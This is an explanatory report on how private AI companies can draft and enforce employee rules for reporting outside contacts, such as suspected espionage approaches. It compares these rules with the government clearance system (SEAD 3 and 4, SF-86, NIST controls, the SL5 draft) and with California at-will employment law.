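# Enforcing contact-reporting rules at private AI companies under at-will employment

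## Contact reporting with and without a security clearance

A contact-reporting rule requires people to tell their employer, or a government agency, about certain contacts with outsiders. These usually include suspicious approaches, such as a stranger at a conference who asks detailed questions about someone's work, and close ties to foreign nationals, such as a romance or a shared flat. The security team uses reports of suspicious approaches to spot possible attempts to recruit staff, and reports of close ties to judge whether a foreign government could use the relationship as leverage. Non-reporting, the failure to report a contact that the rule covers, can be innocent, since people forget and misread rules, or it can be concealment, where the person knowingly hides the contact.

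The best-developed contact-reporting rules in the United States govern classified work. If a person fails to report a contact, the government can revoke their security clearance, and with it their eligibility for access to classified information. Companies that develop advanced AI now face some of the same spying but have no clearances to revoke when an employee fails to report.

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news-agency summary of reporting by The New York Times. The Justice Department said that Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure for China's benefit. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty.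 Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, but they allege that he was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026). If that is true, a company would have wanted to know about the contact.

Companies rely on employees to report contacts because monitoring access logs won't reveal an approach in its early stages. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, said that an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. At that stage, the employee may be the only person at the company who knows that anything has happened.

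### The government's rule, step by step

The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, sets clearance policy for the whole executive branch. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) requires everyone with access to classified information, including contractors, to report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service (Security Executive Agent, 2017). They must also report continuing associations with foreign nationals that involve "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact", and any contact with a foreign national in which the two exchange personal information. They don't have to report casual public contact, but they must report anyone's attempt to obtain classified information through blackmail, enticement or elicitation (drawing information out of someone in what seems like ordinary conversation). People with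 top secret access must also report marriages, live-in partners and any foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days.

A clearance holder must report an activity before it begins or, if that isn't possible, as soon as possible afterwards. For a continuing relationship, the report gives the foreign national's name, citizenship and occupation, the nature of the relationship, and how long and how often the two have been in touch. The clearance holder must update the report only if the relationship changes significantly. Clearance holders must also report on one another, for instance when a colleague shows unexplained wealth or refuses to cooperate with security requirements.

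Contractors must report as well as their cleared employees, under 32 CFR 117.8 (eCFR, *Reporting requirements*). Employees report to the company's facility security officer, and the company reports suspicious contacts to the government agency that oversees it and possible espionage to the FBI. The company must also report "adverse information" about its cleared employees, but not rumour, and dismissing the employee does not remove that duty. Courts have held that the company is not liable for defamation for reports the rule requires.

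The same regulation requires contractors to discipline people who break its rules, and to keep a graduated scale of penalties for security violations and for negligence with classified material. When a contractor reports that someone is culpable, it must state whether the person deliberately disregarded the rules, was negligent, or showed a pattern of carelessness. So even within the clearance system, enforcement depends partly on discipline by the employer.

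The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2021) gives employees everyday examples of what to report, such as a business contact who wants information beyond the scope of the contract or a friend who keeps asking about co-workers and job duties. According to IANS, the agency received more than 22,000 suspicious-contact reports in the period its 2026 report covers, down from about 32,000 in the previous one. The number of incidents in which it identified a foreign entity seeking sensitive information or technology rose slightly, to roughly 2,900. The Department of Defense was overseeing approximately 12,500 cleared contractor entities when its *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) came out as a regulation. If that number has not changed much, the reports come to fewer than two per entity per year. Either suspicious approaches are rarer than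 the headlines suggest, or many go unreported even when clearances are at risk. These figures alone are not enough to tell which.

Once a concern reaches the government, trained adjudicators decide how it affects the person's clearance. They follow SEAD 4, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which sets out thirteen areas of concern and requires them to consider the person as a whole. Under the guideline on foreign influence, failing to report a foreign association when required may disqualify someone, while promptly complying with the reporting rules may count in their favour. The same friendship can therefore count less against an employee if they reported it than if an investigator found it.

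Adjudicators treat lying far more severely than late reporting. Under the guideline on personal conduct, refusing to give investigators full and truthful answers will "normally" lead to an unfavourable decision. But a person who promptly tries in good faith to correct an omission before being confronted with the facts can cite that in mitigation. Adjudicators also consider whether the person volunteered the information.

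The adjudicator may leave the clearance in place with a warning or with conditions that manage a specific risk. The agency may also suspend access while it investigates, or revoke the clearance. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, a post on a trade blog, says that suspending a contractor employee's access requires information that raises "a serious question" about the person's ability or intent to protect national security information, and that a delinquent debt can be enough. SEAD 3 lists revocation as a possible, not automatic, consequence of non-reporting, but adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

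### What gives revocation its force

A private AI company can copy most of the contact-reporting rules for clearance holders into its own policy. It can list reportable contacts, set deadlines, appoint someone to receive reports and write a graduated scale of discipline. But it cannot revoke a security clearance, which is the final sanction under those rules.

A private AI company usually starts from at-will employment, the default in the United States, under which either side may end the job at any time and for any reason the law does not forbid. The employer does not have to prove misconduct or hold a hearing before dismissing someone. Exceptions include bans on discrimination and retaliation, and a contract can give employees more protection.

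A security clearance is the government's decision about a person, so losing one affects more than the person's current job. SEAD 4 requires agencies to record their determinations in shared databases, with narrow exceptions, and someone who loses a clearance at one defence contractor therefore cannot simply take a cleared job at another. They also have little legal recourse, as the Ninth Circuit's *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990) shows. Linda Dorfmont worked on defence contracts at Hughes Aircraft and lost her clearance after sending company data to an outside programmer, a Bulgarian national who was serving a life sentence for his part in an attempted hijacking. The case was about recklessness, not a failure to report. Dorfmont argued that the government had taken away her chosen profession. The court held that she could still earn a living in work that didn't need a Defense Department clearance,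 and that she had no protected interest in work that did.

Someone dismissed by an AI company loses that job and may lose a great deal of money, but no government database bars a competitor from hiring them the following week. A company's closest equivalent to a clearance is access authorisation, its own permission to reach sensitive systems such as those holding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That permission does not carry over to the next employer.

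Courts also play a different role when a security clearance is involved, though the difference does not entirely favour the government. In *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base that serviced Trident nuclear submarines, because of his criminal convictions and his failure to disclose two earlier ones on his job application. Egan said he had not read the form as asking about convictions that old. He could not keep the job without the clearance, so he appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the board could not review the substance of the clearance decision. It wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", and that an outside body without the expertise could not sensibly second-guess a prediction about whether someone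 might compromise secrets. In *Dorfmont* the Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning to review by federal courts and to a private contractor's employee. It left some room for constitutional claims other than due process, but not for an argument that the agency had got the facts wrong.

Clearance decisions involve more internal procedure than at-will dismissals but receive less court review. Before she went to court, Dorfmont received a written statement of reasons, four days of hearings and two appeals within the Defense Department, a process that took about three years. An at-will employer can dismiss someone in an afternoon. But if the former employee alleges a forbidden motive, such as national origin, the *Egan* doctrine does not prevent the court from reviewing the dismissal, and the company may have to explain why it treated this contact as a threat and another as harmless.

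Clearance applicants can also face criminal charges for lying. They must complete Standard Form 86, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016), which requires complete and truthful answers. Knowingly falsifying or concealing a material fact on it is a felony that carries up to five years in prison, according to the form's warning, which ClearanceJobs (2020) quotes. Another ClearanceJobs article explains that prosecutors have generally asked whether the falsehood affected the investigation or its outcome, and that an applicant who understates past marijuana use is very unlikely to face charges. But the same article mentions a case very close to those that contact-reporting rules are meant to catch, in which an applicant prosecuted in Florida had hidden a romance with a foreign national who apparently had connections to a foreign government.

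The form also makes the reporting duty harder to ignore. According to the Department of Defense, the items reportable under SEAD 3 also appear on Standard Form 86, which clearance holders complete again at periodic reinvestigations. Someone who doesn't report a relationship this year can therefore expect a direct written question about it later, and must then either admit the lapse or lie on the form, which is a crime.

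A company can imitate the repeated question with a conflict-of-interest certification, a signed statement, usually annual, in which an employee lists outside interests and relationships or declares that there are none. But it cannot attach the prison term, because the false-statements law covers only matters within the federal government's jurisdiction. A false answer on an employer's own form is ordinarily a disciplinary matter. The company may well fire an employee for it, but it might also have fired them for the contact, and an employee who expects to lose the job either way has less reason to tell the truth.

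### What AI companies do now

As of December 2026, the leading AI companies' publicly known measures on outside contacts are mostly advice, training and hiring. IANS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice to staff during the year, including to avoid strangers at industry events and not to drink alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad, which seems likely to invite discrimination claims. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security briefings use old cases of Russian attempts to entrap American diplomats. In one scenario, foreign intelligence officers sent women with champagne to a diplomat's hotel room, and later tried other women and then men.

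The companies are also building the teams that would receive and investigate reports. Ma, citing figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, reports that Anthropic has made 33 counterintelligence hires so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. Most salaries in this field run from $200,000 to $500,000. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own employees. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

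In at least one public case, an employee's report worked as intended. An engineer in Google's AI division told The New York Times that a woman had struck up a conversation with him at a New York gym earlier in the year. She said her hometown was a small one in California, not far from his own, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. The encounter "felt off" to him, so he told Google's security team, which later informed him that she was probably a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper. A member of the security team estimated that suspected honey-trap incidents, in which an agent uses romance or sex to gain a hold over a target, had nearly doubled in a year.

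The story is encouraging, but the case was easy because the engineer was suspicious from early on, had done nothing he might want to hide, and lost nothing by speaking up. A harder case is an employee who went to the lunch, liked her, and began to wonder about her three months later. O'Neill made a similar point about executives, who may already be emotionally invested by the time a security professional raises concerns. Advice about hotel bars does little for someone in that position, and it is much less clear whether a penalty would do more.

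IANS's account of the staff advice does not mention a duty to report contacts or a penalty for failing to report them, though the companies' internal policies may contain both. The government has not added any compulsory rule to fill this gap. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed agencies to offer willing AI companies help in protecting their technology, including help with vetting personnel.

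Some people at AI companies may already be subject to the stricter federal rules. SEAD 3 covers a contractor's staff only if they have been granted eligibility for access to classified information, but it covers those people wherever they work. An AI researcher who holds a clearance for a classified contract must report under the federal rules as well as any company rule. If the company fires that researcher for hiding a foreign relationship, it must still send the adverse information to the government, and the researcher may also lose the clearance. A colleague who has access to the same model weights but no clearance faces only the rules and penalties the company can impose.

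## Writing a reporting rule that can be enforced

Even an at-will employer has good reasons to write a contact-reporting rule whose breach it can prove. If a dismissed employee alleges discrimination, a signed promise to report is better evidence than a manager's memory of losing confidence in them. Equity plans often attach their harshest terms to dismissal for cause, so a company that relies on those terms may have to show that it had cause as the plan defines it. Employees also need to know the rule to follow it. Many who fail to report a contact have nothing to hide, and a clear rule may be enough to get them to report.

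### Documents that can carry the duty

The code of conduct has the widest reach because it applies to everyone at the company, including recruiters and assistants whom a foreign service might approach because of the people they know. Codes already contain similar duties. Salesforce's requires employees to disclose all outside business activities, even unpaid ones, through a named online portal and to get approval before they start. Requiring approval first works for a side job, which the employee chooses, but an employee can report a stranger's approach at a conference only after it happens. A code of conduct also covers gifts, expenses, harassment and much else, so an employee can plausibly claim to have missed the paragraph on contacts.

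A company can also have employees complete a conflict-of-interest certification, so that they answer a direct question and the company has a dated answer on file. These forms typically cover financial interests, such as investments and second jobs, so a company that wants employees to report a new friend they met at a conference has to add a question about contacts.

An access agreement covers fewer people, because only employees who need access to sensitive systems sign it. The company can refuse access until they sign, and it can ask more of a researcher who handles model weights than of someone in marketing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the US government's main catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). The catalogue counts confidentiality and conflict-of-interest agreements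 as kinds of access agreement, so one signed package can hold all of them.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that AI companies adapt the technology control plan, which firms in other industries have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. A company could put reporting terms in such a plan, but putting them only there would be unwise because they would not bind an American employee who is approached in the same way. A duty that applied only to foreigners would also expose the company to a discrimination claim.

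### What a confidentiality agreement misses

Technology companies routinely have staff sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to pass on or misuse the company's information. An employee who meets an intelligence officer for drinks three times and talks only about football and a divorce has not breached such an agreement, and does not breach it by failing to report the meetings. Confidentiality agreements are therefore not enough, because they do not help early in an approach, when a report would be most useful.

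A company may struggle to prove that an employee has breached a confidentiality agreement. A RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights (the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress) observes that a company can centralise and secure its model weights. Insights are far harder to contain because they sit in code, documents, communications and people's expertise. An employee who copies a file of weights may leave a trace in an access log, but one who explains a training technique over dinner probably won't. Under a contact-reporting rule, the company has to prove only that a reportable contact took place and that the employee did not report it. The company must put the duty to report in writing, and can do so in the confidentiality agreement.

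### Making a breach provable

When a company learns of an unreported contact, the employee may say, perhaps truthfully, that they didn't know about the rule, didn't think it covered this person, still had time to report, or had told their manager. A well-drafted rule makes each of these explanations less likely to be true and easier to check.

A written duty that lists reportable contacts makes clear which contacts employees must report. Having employees sign it makes it hard for them to claim they never saw the rule, though a signature doesn't prove they read it carefully. According to NIST, a signed access agreement includes an acknowledgement that the person has read it, understands it and agrees to abide by it, and an electronic signature is normally enough.

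A company is better off giving employees a fixed number of days to report a contact than requiring them to report "as soon as possible," as the government does under SEAD 3. *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, a post on a job-board blog, argues that the government's wording is harder to satisfy than a fixed deadline, because the clearance holder can't cite a date to show compliance and the adjudicator judges the timing already knowing what happened next. The vagueness suits the government because it gets the benefit of any doubt, but a company can't expect the same from a judge or arbitrator. SEAD 3 itself sets a fixed deadline in one minor case. According to National Law Review, people it covers must report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico within five business days.

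The company also has to define when the reporting period starts, because many friendships become reportable only gradually. According to the blog post's summary of DCSA guidance, an exchange of personal information with a foreign national is reportable only if the employee knows the person's name and nationality, has shared information that the employee would not reasonably expect to be public, and is in recurring contact with the person. A company could copy that test and start the reporting period on the day the last condition is met.

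Naming a recipient in the rule prevents arguments about whether a remark over lunch counted as a report. A sample procedure from FISWG, a Florida working group for security staff at defence contractors, directs employees to the facility security officer or that officer's designee, and lets them report in person, by phone or by e-mail. Spoken reports are easier to make, which matters if the subject is embarrassing, but the recipient should write them down and send the employee a dated receipt. Otherwise the company has no good way to dispute an employee's claim to have reported by phone.

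A reporting rule should state the penalty next to the duty, so that an employee who has to sign it can see on one page both what they must do and what may happen if they don't. The *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) of Trellix, a cybersecurity company, covers reporting in one part and response and remediation in another, several pages later. That order is sensible for the staff who run the programme, but less so for employees who have to sign a rule.

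### Silence and false answers

Even with all of this in place, the company can show that an employee missed the deadline, but not easily why. Its records will look the same whether the employee forgot or was hiding an affair. If the company treats every missed report as concealment, it will punish forgetful people, but it will rarely punish anyone if it assumes they all forgot.

Asking employees directly at regular intervals changes what the company has to prove. An employee who ticks "no" has seen the rule and answered a question about it on a known date. They can no longer say they didn't know the company wanted to be told, and they are unlikely to have forgotten an ongoing relationship while reading a question about it. The company then has to show only that the answer was false and that the employee knew it. Similarly, under American fraud law, a false statement can be fraudulent in itself,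 but silence generally counts only if the person had a duty to speak. If the company punishes the lie, it also doesn't have to argue about whether the friendship was dangerous.

The form has to require a yes or no answer, because an employee who skips the question has not given a false answer. A loosely worded question also allows the kind of excuse that Thomas Egan gave the Navy for leaving out his old convictions. The government's form for clearance applicants asks about close or continuing contact with foreign nationals to whom the applicant is "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) calls these terms somewhat subjective but useful as guideposts. They help prompt an honest employee to mention a friend, but they are less useful for proving that a dishonest one lied, because the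 employee can say they never felt bound. A lie is easier to prove if the question asks about checkable facts, such as whether the employee has met the person more than once or shares a home with them. But such questions also pick up many harmless friendships, especially among staff with family abroad.

Asking employees about their contacts only at hiring is not enough, because someone who answers honestly in their first week may have a different answer two years later. Constantin reports that Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing that people using false identities have sought jobs there. Vetting before hiring is the natural defence against them, but it can't deal with the later pressure on employees that the filing also mentions.

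### Disciplinary steps that bind the employer

Many employee handbooks describe progressive discipline, which usually runs from a spoken warning through written warnings to dismissal. If a handbook promises every employee these steps, courts in many states may treat the promise as an implied contract, even though the job is otherwise at will. An employee who hid a relationship with a suspected intelligence officer could then argue that the company owed them a spoken warning first.

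The usual remedy is to write that the company *may* take any of the listed steps, in any order, and may skip to dismissal. But the more discretion the company keeps, the less employees know what to expect, and the more room managers have to treat similar cases differently, which is what a discrimination lawyer will look for. A reasonable compromise is to state the normal responses to an honest lapse and to a knowing lie, while reserving the right to depart from them. Defence contractors can write their compulsory scale of penalties in the same way.

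### What the security standards ask for

Two controls in NIST's catalogue are directly relevant to writing an enforceable reporting rule. PS-6, on access agreements, requires an organisation to write the agreements, review them at an interval it chooses, and make sure that people sign before they get access. People must sign again when the agreements change or at an interval the organisation sets. PS-8, on personnel sanctions, requires a formal process for people who break security or privacy policies. When that process begins, the organisation must notify designated staff, naming the person and the reason. The organisation can describe the process in the access agreement or in its general personnel policies.

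Neither control mentions contacts with outsiders, so a company could satisfy both without having a contact-reporting rule. PS-8 applies only to breaches of the organisation's established policies. If the company's rule on contacts only gives advice, for example about hotel bars, the formal process can't be used to enforce it. Some companies will need these controls anyway, because FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* lists both in all three of the baselines it shows for cloud services that federal agencies use. An AI company that sells through that programme can add contact reporting to agreements its staff already sign.

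*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further, adapting the NIST controls specifically for AI developers to protect advanced models against the most capable state attackers. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. Its acknowledgements list security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement. The standard is a preliminary draft and is not binding.

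Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical systems. At the two lowest levels, the access agreement contains a standard confidentiality agreement and an acknowledgement of monitoring. Foreign-contact reporting begins at the third level, along with restrictions on second jobs. The fourth level adds travel notification. The fifth, for people with custody of model weights, adds restrictions that apply after they leave the company. Employees sign the agreement again at least once a year and whenever their level changes.

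Thiergart and colleagues also treat confidentiality and contact reporting as separate obligations. Starting the reporting obligation at level three keeps the burden off most staff, but an assistant with no access to models would have no duty under the access agreement to report a stranger who keeps asking about the boss's travel. A company could cover that case in its code of conduct.

The draft also has something close to a direct question. Employees at every level complete a "Private SF-86", a background disclosure packet modelled on the government's form for clearance applicants. The company screens them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. If they fill in the packet afresh each time, and if it keeps the government's question about foreign contacts, even people with no continuing duty to report would have to answer truthfully when asked. The annual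 signature is no substitute, because an employee who signs the agreement again promises to follow the rule in future but doesn't state whether they followed it last year.

The draft contains little on penalties. It provides for an insider-threat team that can suspend access when warning signs appear, but it has no entry for PS-8, the control on personnel sanctions. PS-8 is probably missing because this version covers only measures that take years to prepare. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems holding classified information. At that level, the organisation must notify its information security officer within 24 hours of starting a sanctions process, according to *PS-8 Personnel Sanctions*, a third-party copy of the control on myctrl.tools. This deadline runs from the start of discipline and doesn't limit how long an employee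 may wait before reporting a contact.

Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances but leave open whether it is strong enough. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a revised version of the screening control, lets companies choose between these levels and a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates. The partnership would give more assurance but might need new legal authority. A company that can't wait for a partnership has to rely on the agreements its employees sign.

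### One contact under two rules

A company could put the following clause in its access agreement and attach its list of reportable contacts as Schedule A. The clause is an illustration, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to the relevant state's law.

> 1. You must report every contact described in Schedule A to the Security Team, in person, by phone or on the contact form, within five business days of the day it first fits the description. Telling your manager does not count as a report. The team will send you a dated receipt.
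>
> 2. Each January and July, the company will ask you in writing whether you have had a listed contact that you have not reported. You must truthfully answer yes or no.
>
> 3. If you fail to report, the company may discipline you, remove your access or dismiss you, in any order. Knowingly giving a false answer is serious misconduct, even if the contact was harmless. If you report late but before the company finds out, that will count in your favour. Nothing here changes your at-will employment.
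>
> 4. You do not have to report communications with US federal, state or local authorities or with your own lawyer, or any other communications that whistleblowing or labour law protects.
>
> I have read and understood this clause.
>
> Signature: ____________ Date: ____________

Suppose an engineer with access to model weights meets a foreign investor at a conference in May. They meet twice more, both times for dinner. By the third meeting, on Monday 1 June, she knows his name and nationality and has told him about her debts. She shares no confidential information with him, but she doesn't tell anyone in security about the contact. In September a colleague mentions having seen them together, and when the company asks, she confirms the dinners.

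If the company's code says only that employees should use good judgement in outside relationships and promptly raise any concerns, she has a decent defence. She had no concerns to raise, and she thinks she mentioned the dinners to her team lead, who vaguely remembers it. The company can dismiss her anyway. But if she was born in the investor's country, and a colleague kept his job after staying quiet about a similar friendship, the company will have little on paper to show that it dismissed her because of the contact rather than her origin.

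Under the model clause, with the DCSA test in Schedule A, her deadline was Monday 8 June. The remark to the team lead doesn't count as a report, and the Security Team never issued a receipt. On 1 July she answered "no" to the written question. The argument is now about a few facts, mainly whether she knew his nationality by then. If she says she took him for an American until August, the company needs evidence to contradict her, such as a message in which he mentions his passport. Without it, the company can't prove that she missed the deadline or that she lied. The contact came to light only because a colleague happened to see them, not because of the clause.

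If she had answered "yes" on 1 July, she would have been about three weeks late, and the company could have disciplined her for that. It would also have known about the investor two months sooner and could have asked her what he wanted to know.

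## Dismissing an employee who did not report a contact

Suppose the company wants to dismiss the engineer who said nothing about her dinners with the investor. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, the company barely needs a reason. The California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) makes jobs with no fixed term at will by default. The California Supreme Court's *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2000) allows an at-will employer to act even arbitrarily or inconsistently. California law reads a duty of good faith into every contract, but the court held that this duty can't create job security the two sides never agreed on.

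The company could therefore dismiss the engineer without establishing whether she knew the investor's nationality. Its legal risk comes from the exceptions to at-will employment.

### Promises the employer has made

An implied contract can arise from more than a handbook's disciplinary steps. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), the California Supreme Court allowed a dismissed executive to pursue a claim that his company had broken an implied promise to fire him only for good cause. Evidence of such a promise can include the employer's policies and practices, its assurances of continued employment, the employee's length of service and the customs of the industry.

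*Guz* made these claims harder to win. John Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering company, for more than 20 years when it closed his unit and laid him off. The California Supreme Court held that long service, raises and good reviews do not in themselves amount to a contract, but it gave more weight to Bechtel's written policies. In its termination policy, Bechtel had reserved the right to dismiss employees at its option, but it had also written that poor performers would first be told of their shortcomings and get a chance to improve. The court found that a jury could treat specific provisions like this as binding despite the disclaimer. It was more hesitant but reached the same view of layoff guidelines that Bechtel had given mainly to supervisors. None of this limited Bechtel's right to close a whole unit, so Guz lost on that point.

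Courts would probably read a contact-reporting rule in the same way. In the model clause, the company promises to count a late report in the employee's favour if it comes before the company finds out. If the engineer had come forward on 1 July and the company had fired her that afternoon, she could argue that it broke this promise. The sentence preserving at-will employment would help the company, but it might not defeat her claim. An internal manual for the security team carries a similar risk if it prescribes a warning for a first missed report and employees come to rely on that. A signed agreement that employment is at will protects the company better than a line in a handbook.

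Even a successful claim of this kind has limits. *Guz* confines the employee to contract damages, however unfairly the employer behaved.

### Dismissals that offend public policy

An employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that undermines an important public policy. The leading case is *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which Gordon Tameny alleged that the oil company had fired him for refusing to join an illegal scheme to fix petrol prices. The California Supreme Court allowed him to sue in tort, which makes punitive damages possible.

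An employee who hid a friendship or romance will usually struggle to use this exception. They might invoke the right to privacy in California's constitution, which binds private employers as well as the government. Courts weigh that right against the employer's reasons for asking. A company that guards model weights has a good reason to ask who an employee's partner is, but much less reason to ask for intimate details.

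The employee's position is far stronger if the unreported contact was with a regulator. Suppose a safety researcher speaks to the state attorney general's office about a dangerous AI model and doesn't tell the security team. If the company dismissed the researcher for not reporting the conversation, it would appear to be punishing a whistleblower. The model clause exempts such contacts for this reason.

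*Foley* shows a gap in the protection for employees who do report. Daniel Foley lost his job after telling his employer that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer. The court rejected his public-policy claim because the information served only the company's private interest. California has since extended its whistleblower statute to cover internal reports of suspected lawbreaking. But an employee who reports that a colleague is dating someone from a foreign consulate isn't describing a crime. A company that wants such reports should promise in writing not to retaliate against the employees who make them.

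### Uneven enforcement as evidence of discrimination

An at-will employer may treat similar employees inconsistently, but an employee can use the inconsistency to help prove discrimination. California courts use a three-stage test borrowed from federal law, and *Guz* sets it out in detail.

The engineer would begin by showing that she belongs to a protected group, did her job competently and lost it in circumstances that suggest bias. It might be enough that she was born in the investor's country and that a colleague who also failed to report a contact kept his job. The company must then give a legitimate reason for dismissing her, such as her failure to report and her false answer in July. If it does, she can try to show that this reason is a pretext.

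The company's reason doesn't have to be wise. An honest but mistaken belief that she had lied isn't discrimination in itself, but taking the dinners seriously only because of where she was born is. Judges look for reasons that are implausible, contradictory or changing. But the California Supreme Court held that proof of a false reason isn't always enough, because an employer may lie to cover up something other than discrimination. Guz's age-discrimination claim failed because Bechtel gave a detailed explanation of its choices and he largely conceded it.

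A company can defend unequal penalties if the cases differed, for example because the employee who received the lighter penalty came forward himself or had no access to model weights. The defense is much more convincing if someone wrote the reason down at the time. The company should also examine how it finds its cases. If the security team reads only the e-mail of employees born in China, it will find unreported contacts only among them, and punishing everyone it catches equally won't correct that bias.

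Some states also limit, to varying degrees, an employer's power to punish lawful conduct outside work, so dismissing someone for hiding a relationship is legally safer than dismissing them for the relationship itself.

### Why companies investigate anyway

CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, guidance for California employers, warns that at-will status alone offers little protection against most wrongful-termination suits or complaints of discrimination and retaliation. This is because, under the three-stage test, the court must rule for the employee if the jury believes the employee's initial evidence and the employer offers no reason for the dismissal. A company that dismissed the engineer without finding out what happened would later have to explain its decision from memory.

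The company also has a security reason to investigate before dismissing the employee. It needs to know what the investor asked about and whether he has approached anyone else, and she has little reason to help after she is dismissed. The findings may also determine whether the dismissal counts as for cause, which may affect her equity.

Where a contract or an implied promise allows dismissal only for good cause, an investigation is close to compulsory. In the California Supreme Court case *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall Internat., Inc.* (1998), two women at an insurance brokerage had accused Ralph Cotran, a senior vice-president there, of sexual harassment. The company suspended him, interviewed 21 people over two weeks and dismissed him. At trial, Cotran testified that he had had consensual affairs with both women, which they denied. The jury decided that he had not done what the company dismissed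 him for, and put his lost compensation at $1.78 million.

The state's highest court agreed with the lower court that the case needed a new trial. The jury should have decided whether the employer, acting in good faith after an appropriate investigation, had reasonable grounds for believing the accusations. The employer must have substantial evidence, tell the employee what the alleged misconduct is and give them a chance to respond.

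The majority worried that employers would otherwise need a signed confession or an eyewitness before they could act. Justice Kennard disagreed, arguing that an employer that promises to dismiss only for good cause should have to show that the employee actually committed the misconduct, though it should owe only back pay if it offers to reinstate someone it wrongly dismissed. Her rule would protect innocent employees better, but it would make many contact-reporting cases almost impossible to prove, because private meetings have few witnesses and the dispute is often about what one of the people knew.

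*Cotran* doesn't apply everywhere. In Michigan, as the majority acknowledged, the jury decides for itself whether the misconduct took place. The parties can also define cause more strictly in a contract. And most employees at AI companies are presumably at will, so their employers don't have to meet the *Cotran* standard. It is still a sensible benchmark, because an investigation that meets it also produces the evidence a company needs to answer a discrimination claim.

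The standard leaves room for mistakes. In the California Court of Appeal's *Silva v. Lucky Stores, Inc* (1998), an employer won without a trial even though the court said its investigation "was not perfect" (quoted in *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025, the law firm Seyfarth's guide to California employment law). Courts are less forgiving of an employer that doesn't try to find out the truth. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, describes the *Mendoza* case, in which an employer dismissed both the employee who had complained and the one he had complained about, because their accounts conflicted. The appeal court ordered a new trial because of a faulty jury instruction, but it also inferred that the employer may have wanted only "to clean up the mess". A company that dismissed both employees after one reported the other's contact would also discourage staff from reporting their colleagues.

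### Where the evidence comes from

There are no good public figures on how companies usually discover unreported contacts. The likely ways differ a good deal in what they allow a company to prove.

| How the company learns of the contact | What this can prove | What it often leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague mentions it | The two people met, and roughly when | What they discussed, and what the employee knew about the other person |
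| The employee reports late, or admits it when asked | The contact and its history | Whether the account is complete |
| Company e-mail, calendars, expense claims or travel bookings | Dates, names and sometimes what the employee knew | Anything on a personal phone |
| Social media or a public company register | A friendship, a shared trip or a business tie | When the duty to report began |
| A warning from the FBI or another agency | The other person may work for a foreign government | The evidence behind the warning, and whether the employee knew |

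If the engineer had denied the dinners, the colleague's remark about her would have proved very little. She admitted to them, but her admission does not establish what she knew about the investor in July.

A government warning may be the most alarming evidence and the hardest to use, because the agency may refuse to let the company reveal it, and an employee can't respond properly to an accusation without knowing its basis. The company can treat the warning as a reason to investigate, then rely on its own records and the employee's answers. Before interviewing the employee, it should ask the agency whether doing so would interfere with a federal investigation.

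### From suspicion to decision

Before anyone questions the engineer, the company should turn off automatic deletion and preserve the records. These include her messages and calendar on company systems, the version of the rule she signed, her July answer, and the security team's log, which should show whether she ever made a report. If the company fears she might copy files, it can restrict her access while it investigates.

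The investigator should then interview the colleague who saw the dinners and the team lead who vaguely remembers hearing about them. The team lead's interview should take place before the engineer can compare recollections with him. The engineer's interview should begin with open questions about how the friendship developed and when she learned each fact about the investor. If the investigator starts by saying that the investor is a foreign agent, she will have a strong reason to say that she hardly knew him.

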